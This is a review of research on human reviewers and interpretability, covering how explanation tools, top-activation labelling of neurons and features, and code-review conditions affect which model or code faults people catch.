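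Even with this lenient scoring, participants noticed only 2.5 of the six problems on average. Ten of the 11 doubted that a model trained on 1994 data would work well today, and eight saw that they could not improve the model from 20 misjudged cases, but participants were asked about these two problems almost directly. The other four problems were oddities in the data, which participants noticed only 11 times out of a possible 44. Only one person noticed that the data listed federal employees under three different names.

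Four participants were suspicious of the spike in predicted income at age 38. Another accepted it: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Inspecting more of the model would not have helped, since the chart with the fault was already on the screen.

The researchers call this misuse, meaning that people relied too heavily on the tools. Some participants used a chart to justify an odd result when they should have investigated it. Others trusted the tools because they were popular, and one reasoned that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right". Two participants used the tools too little because the charts explained less than they had hoped. The study had no group without a tool, so it cannot show that the charts caused the misses, but the 2024 experiment did include such a group.

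### Seeing how a model works and noticing when it is wrong

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether people catch a model's mistakes more easily when they can see how it reaches its answers. They ran four preregistered experiments in which 3,800 members of the public estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple model. Some participants saw the model's formula, which among other things added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. Others saw only its predicted price. Both groups were given the same apartments and predictions, so any difference in their results had to come from the display.

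The test case was an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model priced it far too high because it didn't account for how unusual that combination was. In the first two experiments, people who could see the model's formula corrected this price less than people who could not. For a less unusual apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, the two groups' estimates differed from the model's price by similar amounts. People without a model estimated that apartment's price better than people with one, although the model helped with ordinary apartments.

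Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula drew people's attention away from the apartment. The third experiment fits this idea. Participants priced every apartment on their own before seeing the model, and this time seeing the formula did no harm. In the fourth, some participants saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of rooms. Among participants who saw no warning, the formula again made people correct the model less. Those who saw the warning corrected the price more, and the researchers found no significant difference between people who saw the formula and people who didn't.

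People who saw a formula with only two inputs were better at predicting what the model would do, but they still did not catch its worst mistake. The third experiment suggests an easy precaution for model reviewers, which is to read the transcript and form a view before opening the tool's account of it. The warning would be harder to copy because the experimenters already knew which apartments were strange. A real review would need software to find the strange cases, and the software would miss some.

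### Faults that nobody has described in advance

Some faults are harder to guess than the bathroom problem, which was visible to anyone who thought about it. For example, an image model may learn to recognise a disease from a hospital's tag in the corner of an X-ray, because most of the sick patients in its training data came from that hospital. Researchers call such a tag a spurious signal. Explanation tools have exposed spurious signals in well-known demonstrations, including one in which a model identified wolves by the snow behind them.

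Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked whether the tools still work for someone who does not know what to look for. They trained models on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, after adding a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class. To check that a model had really come to depend on the signal, they measured

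spurious score = P(model picks the linked class once the signal is added | it picked another class before)

They counted a model as faulty if this score exceeded 0.85, and as normal if it was below 0.1 for every signal and class.

The researchers then had 200 people assess dog-breed models and rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each for use. About half had trained a model before. Some participants saw heatmaps of the parts of an image that most affected the model's prediction. Others saw the training images that had most influenced the model, or scores for how much it depended on certain named concepts. A control group saw only the model's predictions. The researchers told a randomly chosen half of the participants that there might be spurious signals.

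None of the three kinds of explanation was effective in helping people who had no such warning spot the faulty models. For people who had the warning, Adebayo and colleagues found evidence that only the concept scores worked, and only for signals a person could see in the image. Users must name a concept before they can test it with these scores, so the scores can only confirm a suspicion the user already has. This may be why the demonstrations look so much better than the experiment, since the person giving a demonstration usually knows which signal to look for, such as the snow.

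The heatmaps could also highlight the tag in an X-ray when the model did not depend on it, so a reviewer who trusted them could reject a sound model as well as approve a faulty one. The ratings are an indirect measure, though, because a participant might rate a model lower for reasons unrelated to the planted signal.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, more positively, that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown spurious signals, and offers a way to score different kinds of explanation on this task. Even when an explanation scores well, a reviewer still has to recognise the model's fault from the explanation, which participants in the dog-breed study had trouble doing.

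Adebayo and colleagues report that a large 2021 user study by Nguyen and colleagues found heatmaps no more effective on image tasks than showing people the most similar training images.

### Feeling informed and being right

People in these studies were often pleased with tools that had not helped them much. The 11 data scientists who noticed 2.5 problems out of six rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. In the 2024 experiment, people who were less confident in their answers tended to be more accurate, and so did people who thought that the data and model contained errors. These correlations were weak, between 0.25 and 0.30 in size. Kaur and colleagues calculated them across all five groups combined and treat them as ideas for later research. The control group was more accurate and more cautious than the others, which could produce such correlations even if doubt did not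 improve anyone's answers.

Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, measured participants' perceived and actual understanding separately. They built a dashboard for judging whether a job-recommendation system treats groups fairly, and tested it with 35 human-resources employees and 35 job seekers. The data were synthetic, with known biases built in. Participants picked an attribute, such as gender, and named the group that fared worst.

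Of the 70 participants, 42 named the right group. Another 14 gave unclear answers, typically "gender" instead of "female", and 14 were wrong. The task was fairly easy, because the dashboard displayed each group's score. Participants did much worse on a test of what the scores meant, where the median was 40% before they used the dashboard and 43% after. How well people felt they understood correlated only weakly with their test results (0.26) and more strongly with how familiar they already were with fairness measures (0.51).

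Verheyden and colleagues tested whether time on the task, felt understanding, tested understanding and mental effort predicted success, and only time was a significant predictor. This agrees with the 2024 experiment, where the slowest group was the most accurate. But nobody assigned participants a pace, so the people who took longer may just have been more conscientious. Clicks and other records of use did not predict understanding, perhaps because curious people and confused people click on the same things.

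Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, come closer to the inspection of large language models, because they used a display based on a language model's internal activity. They asked 80 people to write instructions for a chatbot that would give emotional support. About half then saw a chart of the traits that the instructions were likely to produce, such as empathy, toxicity or sycophancy (a habit of flattering and agreeing with the user). For each trait, the researchers had found a direction in the model's activity by taking the average activity during responses that showed the trait and subtracting the average during responses that showed its opposite. The chart showed how far the activity at the end of the instructions pointed in that direction.

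Participants who used the chart rated its helpfulness at 6.0 out of 7 and their wish to use it again at 6.1. They also reported more trust in their chatbot than the control group did (5.6 against 5.1). But they revised their instructions no more often than the control group, ended up with chatbots that had similar traits, and felt no better able to foresee unwanted behaviour. The gain in trust is also doubtful, because it was the only significant difference among ten comparisons of questionnaire answers, and trust had not grown significantly more during the session than it had in the control group.

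Before seeing the chart, participants misjudged 11 of 15 traits. For example, they expected their chatbots to be more empathetic, encouraging, factual and honest, and less sycophantic, than the model's activity indicated. This suggests that such a chart could be useful, but Karny and colleagues did not ask for the predictions again afterwards, so they could not tell whether it had made participants more accurate. The chart tracked empathy well but tracked the tendency to make things up poorly, so extra trust would be least justified where a false answer could do harm. Still, one participant who had asked for honesty saw in the chart that honesty had little weight in the model, and then caught the chatbot stating something false.

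### What carries over to large language models

Most of these experiments used models that are tiny by current standards, with inputs that fit in a table or a single image. Even the chatbot study used a language model with only about three billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The sessions were also short. Many participants finished the main questions in under five minutes, whereas a serious review of a new model can take many days of expert time. The effects are therefore unlikely to be the same size in reviews of large models.

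The experimenters also chose the questions, which probably made the faults easier to find. A participant who has to explain the relationship between age and income will at least look at the chart for age. Someone reviewing a language model has to decide which of millions of features to look at, without a question to direct them to the faulty one. But a professional reviewer has more reason to be careful than an online volunteer paid a flat fee.

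Reviewers at work can also turn to colleagues. Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020), in *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, interviewed 22 practitioners from 20 companies and found that people in different roles often worked together to make sense of a model, including some whose job was to look for ways to break it. None of the experiments tested teams. A colleague may catch what one reviewer misses, but colleagues who all start from the same chart could also make the same mistake.

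The finding that people did better without a tool is the hardest to apply to large models, because the control group in the 2024 experiment could examine the 14 columns of data directly. Nobody can read a large model's activations that way, so a reviewer without tools would have to rely on the model's outputs. A fair experiment would have one group of reviewers use a feature browser and another spend the same hours on transcripts, then count the planted faults each group finds.

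Reviewers' difficulty in finding a fault that nobody has described seems more likely to carry over to larger models, because it comes from lacking a hypothesis. A larger model has more places to look, and its size doesn't help the reviewer decide what to look for. People's readiness to accept a neat display probably carries over too. The older studies may be too optimistic about this, because the labels on their charts were usually right (the input called "age" really was age), while labels for a language model's features are guesses.

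In their 2020 study, Kaur and colleagues also tested what happens when labels are wrong. They surveyed 197 practitioners and gave about half of them charts with the input names rearranged, so that the least important inputs appeared to be the most important. This group was less confident that the model was reasonable. One wrote, "what the heck is happening with the 37/38 year olds?" But they were not significantly more likely to voice suspicions or significantly less willing to deploy the model, and about two-thirds of all respondents rated it ready. The practitioners at least had some idea of what ought to affect a person's income, whereas a reviewer who reads a wrong label on a feature inside a language model has much less general knowledge to check it against.

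## Annotation studies: judging a unit by its strongest activations

A person or another model usually labels a neuron or feature from its top-activating examples. The same procedure applies to any other unit whose response to an input is a single number. A researcher runs a large collection of texts through the model, records the unit's activation on each and sorts the texts from strongest to weakest activation. The labeler then reads the first ten or twenty, looks for something they have in common and records it as the label. Careful labelers also look at a few texts that activate the unit weakly.

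Reading only the strongest activations saves time. One commonly used collection contains 164,246 questions from the website Quora. At five seconds a question, reading all of them to label one neuron would take 228 hours, while reading the ten that activate it most strongly takes 50 seconds. At that rate, one person could review a layer of 768 neurons in about 11 hours.

Besides speed, another argument for starting with a unit's strongest activations is that they affect the model's predictions most, so a label most needs to get them right. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) endorses this argument. But a label that fits the strongest activations in one list may not fit the weaker ones, or the strongest ones in a different list.

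### Neuron 221

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) was the first paper to demonstrate the problem clearly. BERT is a 2018 language model that can represent a whole sentence as a list of 768 numbers, and the researchers treated each number as the activation of one neuron.

The researchers began with questions from Quora. Those that most strongly activated neuron 221 asked about the meaning of songs, including Eric Clapton's "Angel" and "Mad World" by Tears for Fears, so the neuron seemed to detect questions about songs. When the researchers used passages from Wikipedia, the top sentences began with a date and reported an event, such as a pilot ramming a bomber in 1940 or the band Queen signing a record contract. In the top sentences from novels, people took objects out of something, such as a document from a briefcase, a business card from a pocket,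 or a walkie-talkie from a coat. Any one of these lists would have justified a confident label for the neuron, but the three labels would have had nothing in common, even though the model was the same each time.

To find out how common this was, the researchers picked neurons at random and ranked sentences from four datasets by how strongly they activated each one. They also ranked sentences along random directions, which are randomly weighted mixtures of all 768 neurons. Two annotators from the team looked at each set of ten sentences and noted any pattern they found. They knew which dataset the sentences came from, but not whether the ten were top-ranked or drawn at random.

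| Where the ten sentences came from | Number annotated | Both found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top of the list for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Top of the list for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Drawn at random | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% |

Across the four datasets, the annotators found 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron on average. When they saw a pattern in a neuron's top ten sentences, about seven of the ten fit it.

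The 14% in the bottom row understates the risk that a reviewer working alone will see a pattern in a random set. When each annotator's verdict is counted separately, people reported a pattern in about a third of the randomly assembled sets.

### Where the patterns come from

The datasets are one of three causes that Bolukbasi and colleagues give. Quora questions, Wikipedia passages and sentences from novels each cover a narrow part of English, and BERT represents them so differently that a simple classifier could usually identify which dataset a sentence came from. The sentences that activate a direction most strongly therefore come from a different region of BERT's space in each dataset. Pooling the datasets would often not help. In 62% of comparisons between two datasets on the same neuron, the ranges of the top ten activations did not overlap, so a pooled top ten would have come entirely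 from one dataset.

The datasets explain why the pattern changes, but not why there is one at all. The researchers suggest that a pattern appears because BERT places similar sentences close together. The sentences furthest along any direction are therefore likely to be neighbours, and neighbours tend to share a topic whether or not the direction is related to it. To test this, the researchers compared how closely the top sentences resembled one another with how closely each resembled its nearest neighbours. The two measures agreed better where annotators had seen a pattern than where they had not (0.026 against 0.010 on an overlap score with a maximum of 1). Both scores are low, but the difference was statistically significant.

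A few unusual sentences also took up a disproportionate share of the lists. One question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 of the 768 neurons, and the 1% of Quora questions that were least like the others filled 48% of all top-ten places. Someone who read every neuron's top ten would see only 4,551 different questions, or 2.8% of the collection. The illusion remained when the researchers left out the most unusual 10%, so outliers are not the main explanation.

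Annotator error is the remaining cause. The six annotators differed widely in how readily they saw patterns. The most sceptical found 0.56 patterns per direction and the most generous found 1.6.

### Why the random directions matter most

Training shapes what each neuron does, so it is reasonable to hope that a neuron stands for something. Nobody has the same reason to expect it of a direction with weights drawn at random. If a clear pattern among the top sentences were good evidence that a unit had learned a concept, random directions should have produced far fewer patterns than neurons, and they produced about as many. In terms of probabilities,

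P(pattern | neuron) / P(pattern | random direction) = 0.80 / 0.82 ≈ 0.98

A ratio near 1 means that finding a pattern is almost no evidence that the unit is special. The samples are too small to rule out a modest difference, but the test would be useful only if the difference were large. Comparing neurons only with randomly drawn sentences would have hidden this weakness, because a result of 80% against 14% makes the method look very effective.

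Random directions may well carry some meaning too, because if BERT spreads its concepts over many neurons, a random mixture of neurons will pick up a little of several concepts. But the labels are still unreliable, since they changed with the dataset for both neurons and random directions.

By looking at the whole range of activations, the researchers found that some of BERT's neurons do track something consistent. They divided the sentences into five groups by activation and counted common words in each group. For 1.9% of neuron-word pairs, far more than chance would produce, the word became steadily more or less frequent from group to group in all four datasets. The words were often very ordinary ones, such as "can", "is" and "are", which a person reading ten sentences about pop songs would be unlikely to notice.

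Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets. This takes little time, only three or four times the original 50 seconds. It would have revealed the problem with the song label at once, but not what neuron 221 does.

BERT is small and old, and the main experiment covered only its last layer, with one activation per sentence. Researchers now mostly study features from sparse autoencoders, one token at a time. Because so few of these features are active at once, there is more reason to expect meaning in them than in a random direction.

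### What the top of the list cannot test

A label can be wrong by being too broad or too narrow, and top examples are much better at exposing one of these errors than the other. Two standard measures separate them:

recall = P(the label fits the input | the unit is active)

precision = P(the unit is active | the label fits the input)

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates them with an imaginary neuron that responds only to pets. The six test pictures show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and the neuron is active on the first three. The last column gives intersection over union, which is the number of pictures where the label fits and the neuron is active, divided by the number where at least one of these is true.

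| Label | Recall | Precision | Intersection over union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Somebody who sees only the three pictures that activate the neuron can reject the label "dog", because one of them is a cat, but can't reject "animal", because it fits all three. The evidence against "animal" is the bear, the monkey and the flamingo, which never appear among the top examples because the neuron doesn't respond to them. Asking people whether a label fits the top examples therefore doesn't test precision, and it measures recall only over the inputs that activate the unit most strongly.

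For a safety reviewer, the two errors have different consequences. Suppose a feature labelled "deception" responds only to deception in detective stories. Every top example might fit the label, and a reviewer who used the feature as an alarm would learn that the label was too broad only after the feature missed a case, such as the model deceiving somebody in a business email.

Oikarinen and colleagues collected 18 ways to score a label and ran two checks on them. In one, they randomly deleted half of the marks that recorded where a concept was present, which made the label too narrow. In the other, they added marks, which made the label too broad. A sound score should fall in both checks. Only five passed: intersection over union, correlation, cosine similarity, the F1 score (which averages recall and precision) and the area under the precision-recall curve. Recall failed because marking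 more inputs as fitting the label can never lower it.

Several evaluations of neurons and features in language models have mixed top examples with random ones, but this compromise also failed to cover both errors, probably because most concepts are rare. If a label fits 300 texts in 50,000 and the unit doesn't activate on two-thirds of them, ten random texts have only about a 4% chance of including one of those 200.

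### Paying people to look beyond the top

The obvious remedy is to check the label on every input, but this is expensive. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Top Activations*, put the price at about $600 to check one label for one neuron against 50,000 images, using paid raters on the crowd-work site Amazon Mechanical Turk. A few thousand neurons would cost about a million dollars. The score they wanted was the correlation between a neuron's activation and the presence of the concept:

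correlation = average over all images of (standardised activation × standardised concept presence)

where standardising means subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation.

A small random sample would usually miss a rare concept, so the researchers favoured images likely to contribute most to the average. An image's contribution depends on whether the concept is present, which the raters had not yet judged. The researchers therefore estimated this first using SigLIP, a model that takes little compute to run, to score how well the label's text matched each image. They selected four-fifths of the images using these scores and one-fifth uniformly at random.

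The random fifth gave every image some chance of selection, so the researchers could correct for the uneven sampling with the inverse-probability weights described in the theory section. It also limited the influence of any one image. Even an image with a negligible SigLIP score had a fifth of the chance it would have had under uniform sampling, so its weight could be at most five.

Raters also make mistakes, about 23% of the time by the researchers' estimate. When a concept is rare, wrong marks far outnumber correct ones. If a concept appeared in 50 of the 50,000 images and one person with that error rate judged them all, they would correctly mark about 38 of the 50 and wrongly mark about 11,500 others. A majority vote among three people helps less than it seems to, because it ignores how rare the concept is.

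The researchers used Bayes' rule to account for rarity. If a concept has a 5% chance of being present before anyone looks, and two of three raters say they see it, the negative vote cancels one of the positive votes. The remaining positive vote multiplies the odds by 0.77/0.23, or about 3.3, which raises the probability to only 15%. A majority vote would have recorded the concept as present. Three positive votes raise the probability to 66%. The researchers could also replace the flat 5% with SigLIP's guess for each image.

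Better sampling cut the number of images needed by a factor of about 13, and the new way of combining ratings cut the number of ratings per image by a factor of about three. Together they reduced the cost of a study of 1,000 labels from about $90,000 to $2,160. These estimates depend a good deal on how reliable raters are. An earlier version, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025), reported a 150-fold saving and a rater error rate of 13%, based on a trial with five neurons chosen for their unambiguous concepts. The later trial used ten neurons.

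The main study compared five automatic labelling methods on 100 neurons from each of two image-recognition models, with 180 images per neuron and three raters per image. Linear Explanations scored highest. It normally describes a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, such as three parts dog to two parts cat, but the study limited it to one concept. *Beyond Top Activations* attributes its success to the fact that, of the five methods, only Linear Explanations is designed to fit the whole range of activations. Two elaborate methods that write labels with large language models did no better than simpler ones, because they focus on the strongest examples and often produce labels that are too specific.

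The evaluation may have favored Linear Explanations, because the method used SigLIP to find its concepts and SigLIP also supplied the starting probabilities for the ratings. With a flat starting probability, the method still came first for both models, but its lead over the runner-up was no longer statistically significant.

Even the winner's correlation averaged only about 0.2, which accounts for about 4% of the variation in a neuron's activation. The low score is partly due to the neurons themselves. One responded to both trains and invertebrates, which no single concept could describe, while another seemed to respond only to ibexes and mountain goats and scored above 0.5. Neurons in image models may also be harder to label than a language model's features, which ought to be more specific.

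SigLIP without human raters had an error only about 15% higher than the human study. For everyday concepts in photographs, a team with a small budget might reasonably let a model do the first check and have people review the doubtful cases.

### Predicting a response without writing a label

A label can score low because the unit is hard to understand or because the label describes it badly, and the score alone doesn't distinguish the two. *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) raises this problem for sparse autoencoders. Most evaluations of them start from a one-sentence explanation and test how well a language model can use it to predict activations.

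Experiments on image models have asked people to predict a unit's response instead of using written labels. The participant sees images that activate a unit strongly and others that activate it weakly, then picks which of two new images activates it more. Random guesses would be right 50% of the time. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2021), Borowski and colleagues found that people were right 92% of the time after seeing real photographs, and 82% after seeing artificial images that software had generated to activate the unit as strongly as possible. Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) ran a much larger test, with over 130,000 responses on nine models. People found none of the newer models easier to predict than GoogLeNet, which dates from 2014.

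So top examples carry information that people can use. The task is lenient, though, because the new images also come from the extremes of the unit's range. A person can tell a very strong response from a very weak one without knowing how the unit responds in between, where most inputs lie. Oikarinen and colleagues class the score in the 2023 test as close to the area under the ROC curve (the chance of ranking a positive case above a negative one), a measure that failed their checks.

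### Which units to show

Choosing which units to show in a research paper raises the same selection problem. Readers usually see a handful of units, and their impression of the whole model depends on how the researchers chose them.

Kissane and colleagues drew 30 features at random from each layer of GPT-2 Small, an early language model, and two of them judged whether each feature had a clear explanation. Their standard was fairly strict, since they looked for a pattern in all 20 top examples and also in examples of weaker activation. On average they judged 80% of the features interpretable, ranging from 97% in the best layers to 60% in the worst. With only 30 features per layer, the 95% confidence interval for the worst layer runs from 41% to 77%. The percentages also exclude features that never became active in 100,000 inputs. The judges were assessing their own work, and they had no random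 directions for comparison. The missing comparison is a serious gap given what the BERT study found.

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) provides the most useful comparison, because the same raters judged random and selected units from one small language model, Pythia-70M. The raters saw the tokens and texts that activated each unit, wrote a description and rated the unit's interpretability from 0 to 100. The selected units were the 30 with the largest estimated effect on a task (a later section covers this kind of selection). The two tasks were making verbs agree with their subjects and guessing people's professions from short biographies.

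| How the researchers chose the units | Neurons | Features |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 32.6 | 52.8 |
| Largest effect on verb agreement | 30.2 | 62.3 |
| Largest effect on guessing professions | 36.0 | 81.5 |

Features scored higher than neurons in every row, so selection does not explain why they have an advantage, but the size of that advantage depends on how the units were selected. The gap is 20 points among random units and 45 among those selected for the profession task. A reader who saw only the selected features would overestimate the typical feature's score by up to 29 points.

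The researchers selected these features for their influence, not for looking neat, but many of the influential ones in the profession task detected gendered names and pronouns, which are easy to recognise. Selection bias can therefore arise even when researchers are not trying to impress. The raters' habits may also have affected the scores, because they tended to describe features by topic and overlook grammar, which would lower the scores of features for verb agreement. The raters came from an online group of machine-learning researchers interested in AI safety, and Marks and colleagues expect that ordinary people's ratings would vary more.

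Misleading examples are even easier to produce by deliberate selection. Bolukbasi and colleagues drew sets of sentences at random, and 14% of the sets had a pattern that satisfied both annotators. Someone who looked through 100 such sets would have about 14 good examples, enough for several figures, without having found anything about the model. This is the basis for the charge of cherry-picking. Readers can't settle that charge from the figures alone, because the figures don't show how many units the researchers looked at and set aside.

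Researchers usually reply that selected examples are meant to suggest hypotheses, and that they have to start somewhere. Kissane and colleagues show how this can work. They found a feature that activates when a word that was followed by "board" earlier in the text appears again, as when "black" returns after "blackboard". They wrote a simple program to find such places and compared its results with the feature's activations. The strongest activations nearly all fitted the description, while some of the weaker ones did not. They also searched a million tokens for places where the pattern occurred but the feature was silent, a check on the description's precision that top examples cannot provide. They found 68, read them all, and concluded that "board" would have been a poor prediction there. They reached this explanation only after seeing the exceptions, but 68 in a million tokens is a small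 number.

They then asked whether the feature was unique. Using a rule based on which part of the model produced each feature, they selected 586 candidates that might do the same for other words. Of these, 450 passed an automatic test of the behaviour, compared with three of 500 features in a control group. Although a hand-picked example suggested the idea, the evidence that such features are common came from features chosen by a rule.

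## Experiments in code review: what directs attention and what is missed

Researchers can measure what reviewers miss much more easily in computer code than in a large model, because nobody has a complete list of a model's faults. In a program, researchers can plant faults and record which files a reviewer has on screen, where the reviewer looks and how long each part takes. The results are also directly relevant to reviewers of AI models, who have a great deal of code to check.

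### The first file and the last

Review tools such as GitHub and Gerrit list the files of a pull request alphabetically, regardless of their importance. *First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and colleagues, 2022) tested whether this order affects what reviewers do and what they find.

The researchers began with 219,476 pull requests from 138 popular Java projects, of which 26,685 had at least one comment from a human reviewer. They focused on changes with at most ten files and counted only the first comment in each discussion, because a long argument about one line says little about where people looked. The first files had the most comments and the last files the fewest. The correlation between position and comments was weak but clear, at −0.20, and it was −0.15 when the researchers used only the code as its author first submitted it. The pattern remained in a statistical model that controlled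 for the number of changed lines, the number of people commenting and whether the file was a test. According to the model's coefficients, the last of five files has about 24% lower odds of receiving any comment than the first, if the two are otherwise alike.

Later files may have needed fewer comments, so the researchers also ran an experiment. They asked 106 people, most of them software developers, to review a change with five short Java files. They planted one fault in the first file and another in the last, choosing at random which fault came first, and renamed the files to keep the list alphabetical. They did not tell the reviewers about the faults.

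One was a "corner case" fault. The documentation said customers at membership levels 2 to 4 should get a 10% discount, but the code gave it only to levels 3 and 4. The other was a missing "break" statement in code that set shipping costs by country. Without it, the program continued from the United Kingdom case into the default case and doubled the cost.

| Fault | Found when its file came first | Found when its file came last | Change in odds | p-value |
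|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corner case | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) | −64% | 0.011 |
| Missing break | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) | −31% | 0.346 |

The 64% figure is a reduction in odds, which are the number of people who found the fault divided by the number who did not. For the corner case, the odds were 34/22, or 1.55, when the file came first and 18/32, or 0.56, when it came last. The probability of finding the fault fell by less, about two-fifths, from 61% to 36%.

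The 64% figure also applies only to the corner case. The paper's discussion at one point attributes it to "a defect" in general, which overstates the result. For the missing break, the researchers found no significant effect of position, but with so few people the true change in odds could lie anywhere between about 68% lower and 49% higher. The results for the two faults also don't differ significantly from each other, so it is too early to conclude that position matters for one type of fault and not for the other.

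Fregnan and colleagues plausibly suggest that if attention declines over the course of a review, reviewers should start to miss faults that need reasoning before they miss others. They did not test this idea. To find the corner case, a reviewer has to read the documentation, work out what the code does and notice the mismatch. An experienced programmer can recognise a missing break by its shape, without following the logic.

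In the screen records, reviewers had the first file in view for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. They generally did open the last file, so they probably missed most of the faults there because they looked too briefly. When the researchers revealed the faults and asked reviewers whether a file's position had affected their chances of finding them, about three-quarters said no.

### How much position explains

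The main published criticism is Shape of Code's *Impact of number of files on number of review comments*, a blog post that reanalyses both datasets. In the pull requests, the number of comments fell by about 16% with each successive file, which would leave the fifth file with half as many as the first. In the experiment, the reanalysis found that reviewers did better on the first file, an advantage about equal to three more years of Java experience. However, its model explained almost none of the variation in who found which fault, so the effect of file position is tiny compared with that of other factors.

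The criticism is right about the variance, but a factor that explains little variance can still be worth acting on. With the two faults pooled, reviewers found 60 of 106 in the first file (57%) and 42 of 106 in the last (40%). Position accounts for only about 3% of the variance because many people missed the fault in the first file and many found the one in the last, so it gives little help in predicting whether a particular reviewer will find a particular fault. Moving a file from last to first, however, can raise the chance of finding a fault in it by about 17 points without asking anyone to work longer.

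Moving some files to the top of the list draws attention away from those that end up at the bottom. Putting the riskiest files first helps only if somebody knows which files those are. If nobody does, two reviewers could start from opposite ends of the list, so that no file comes last for both.

### Large changes and scattered faults

Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli, in *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*, studied the size of a change and how widely a fault was spread across it. Fifty people, nearly all professional developers, reviewed three changes to a text editor, first a small one with 31 displayed lines of new code and then two large ones with 233 and 490.

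For a direct comparison, the researchers planted the same type of fault, a function call that passed two values in the wrong order, in the small change and in one of the large ones. Reviewers found it 76% of the time in the small change. In the large change, which had two such faults, they found each between 32% and 40% of the time. Counting faults of all types, they found 59% of those in the small change and 35% of those in the large ones.

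The time reviewers spent per line may explain much of this. They spent about 8.5 minutes on the small change, or 16 seconds a line, but only about three seconds a line on the longest change and seven on the other large one. Baum and colleagues could not tell whether the large changes overloaded people or people chose to put in less effort per line. Tiredness may also have contributed, since the small change always came first, although reviewers found the swapped values about equally often in their first and second large reviews.

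Time spent reviewing was the best predictor of how many faults a person found. Across the three reviews, which contained 22 faults, people who spent 15 minutes longer found about one more fault. This is one of the few direct estimates of the speed-accuracy trade-off in review, but people set their own pace, so the slower reviewers may also have been more careful.

The researchers also expected working memory, the capacity to hold information in mind while using it, to matter. To measure it, they had 45 of the participants remember letters while doing sums. The scores had almost no relationship with the total number of faults found, but they correlated modestly (0.24) with finding faults that a reviewer can see only by combining knowledge of several parts of the code. The swapped values are an example, because the reviewer has to compare the order in one place with the order in another. For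 faults visible in a single place, the correlation was −0.01.

A reviewer who opens a model's features or transcripts one by one has a similar difficulty with a fault that shows only when two items are considered together. Each item can look harmless on its own, and the reviewer has to remember the first when they reach the second, which may be much further down the list.

One remedy would be to put related pieces of code next to each other. Baum and colleagues compared orders that their theory predicted to be good with ones it predicted to be bad. In the most promising comparison, 18 reviewers found 9.1 faults an hour with the better order and 6.3 with the worse, but the difference could have been chance. In another, reviewers did better with the good order judging by medians, but worse judging by averages. The study had fewer than the 60 people it needed to answer this question, and the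 researchers had to split them into three groups, so the result is inconclusive and not evidence against the theory.

### What the eyes settle on

Reviewers also read unevenly within a file. In *Analyzing Individual Performance of Source Code Review Using Reviewers’ Eye Movement*, Uwano, Nakamura and colleagues tracked the eyes of five graduate students as they looked for one planted fault in each of six programs, none longer than 23 lines. The students usually skimmed the whole program and then returned to a few places. They looked at 73% of the lines in the first 30% of the review time.

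The researchers timed this first scan until the student had looked at 80% of the lines. When the scan took less than 0.8 of the average time, students needed up to 2.5 times the average time to find the fault. When it took longer, they found the fault faster than average. Uwano and colleagues suggest that a careful scan helps reviewers spot suspicious places, while reviewers who hurry get stuck on harmless lines. If so, cutting a few seconds from the scan can add minutes to the review. The evidence is thin, though, because it comes from 27 usable reviews by five people. A slow scan may also just mean that the student was already working out the logic. It is also unclear what reviewers could do instead with a system that no one can skim from end to end.

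After the reviews, the students explained their thinking twice, once with only the code and once while watching a replay of their own eye movements. They gave much more specific reasons with the replay. One student had passed over some code that reads the user's input, thinking it "correct because it is written in a typical way". Reviewers can thus also use familiarity as a cue for what to skip, which would make them more likely to miss a fault in code that looks ordinary.

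In *Tracing Software Developers' Eyes and Interactions for Change Tasks*, Kevic, Walters and colleagues (2015) followed 22 developers working on a more realistic program of 38,000 lines. The developers were trying to fix reported bugs, so they had a reason to look for particular things, which a reviewer may not have. They looked at only about a third of the lines in each method (a named block of code that does one job). They looked longest at calls to other methods, for 4.1 seconds on average, and next longest at lines that introduce a variable, for 1.8 seconds. They looked at the line that gives a method's name and inputs for 1.1 seconds, and in 319 of 688 cases nobody looked at it. A reviewer who also skips that line could easily miss a call that passes two values in the wrong order, because that line shows the correct order.

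In four methods that the researchers examined closely, about 58% of moves from line to line stayed with the same variable, so the developers seem to have been following the data. When they moved between methods, only 4% of their moves followed a call, while 37% went to the method directly above or below. Some of the moves to adjacent methods may have been only glances, but they suggest that position affects attention even when people are free to look anywhere.

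The study also shows how hard it is to measure coverage. The eye tracker recorded an average of 12.5 methods per task, but the log of clicks and edits recorded only 6.0. Relying on the log would therefore miss about half of what the developers saw. Counting every method they looked at as inspected would overstate coverage, because they never read two-thirds of the lines.

### The author as a cue

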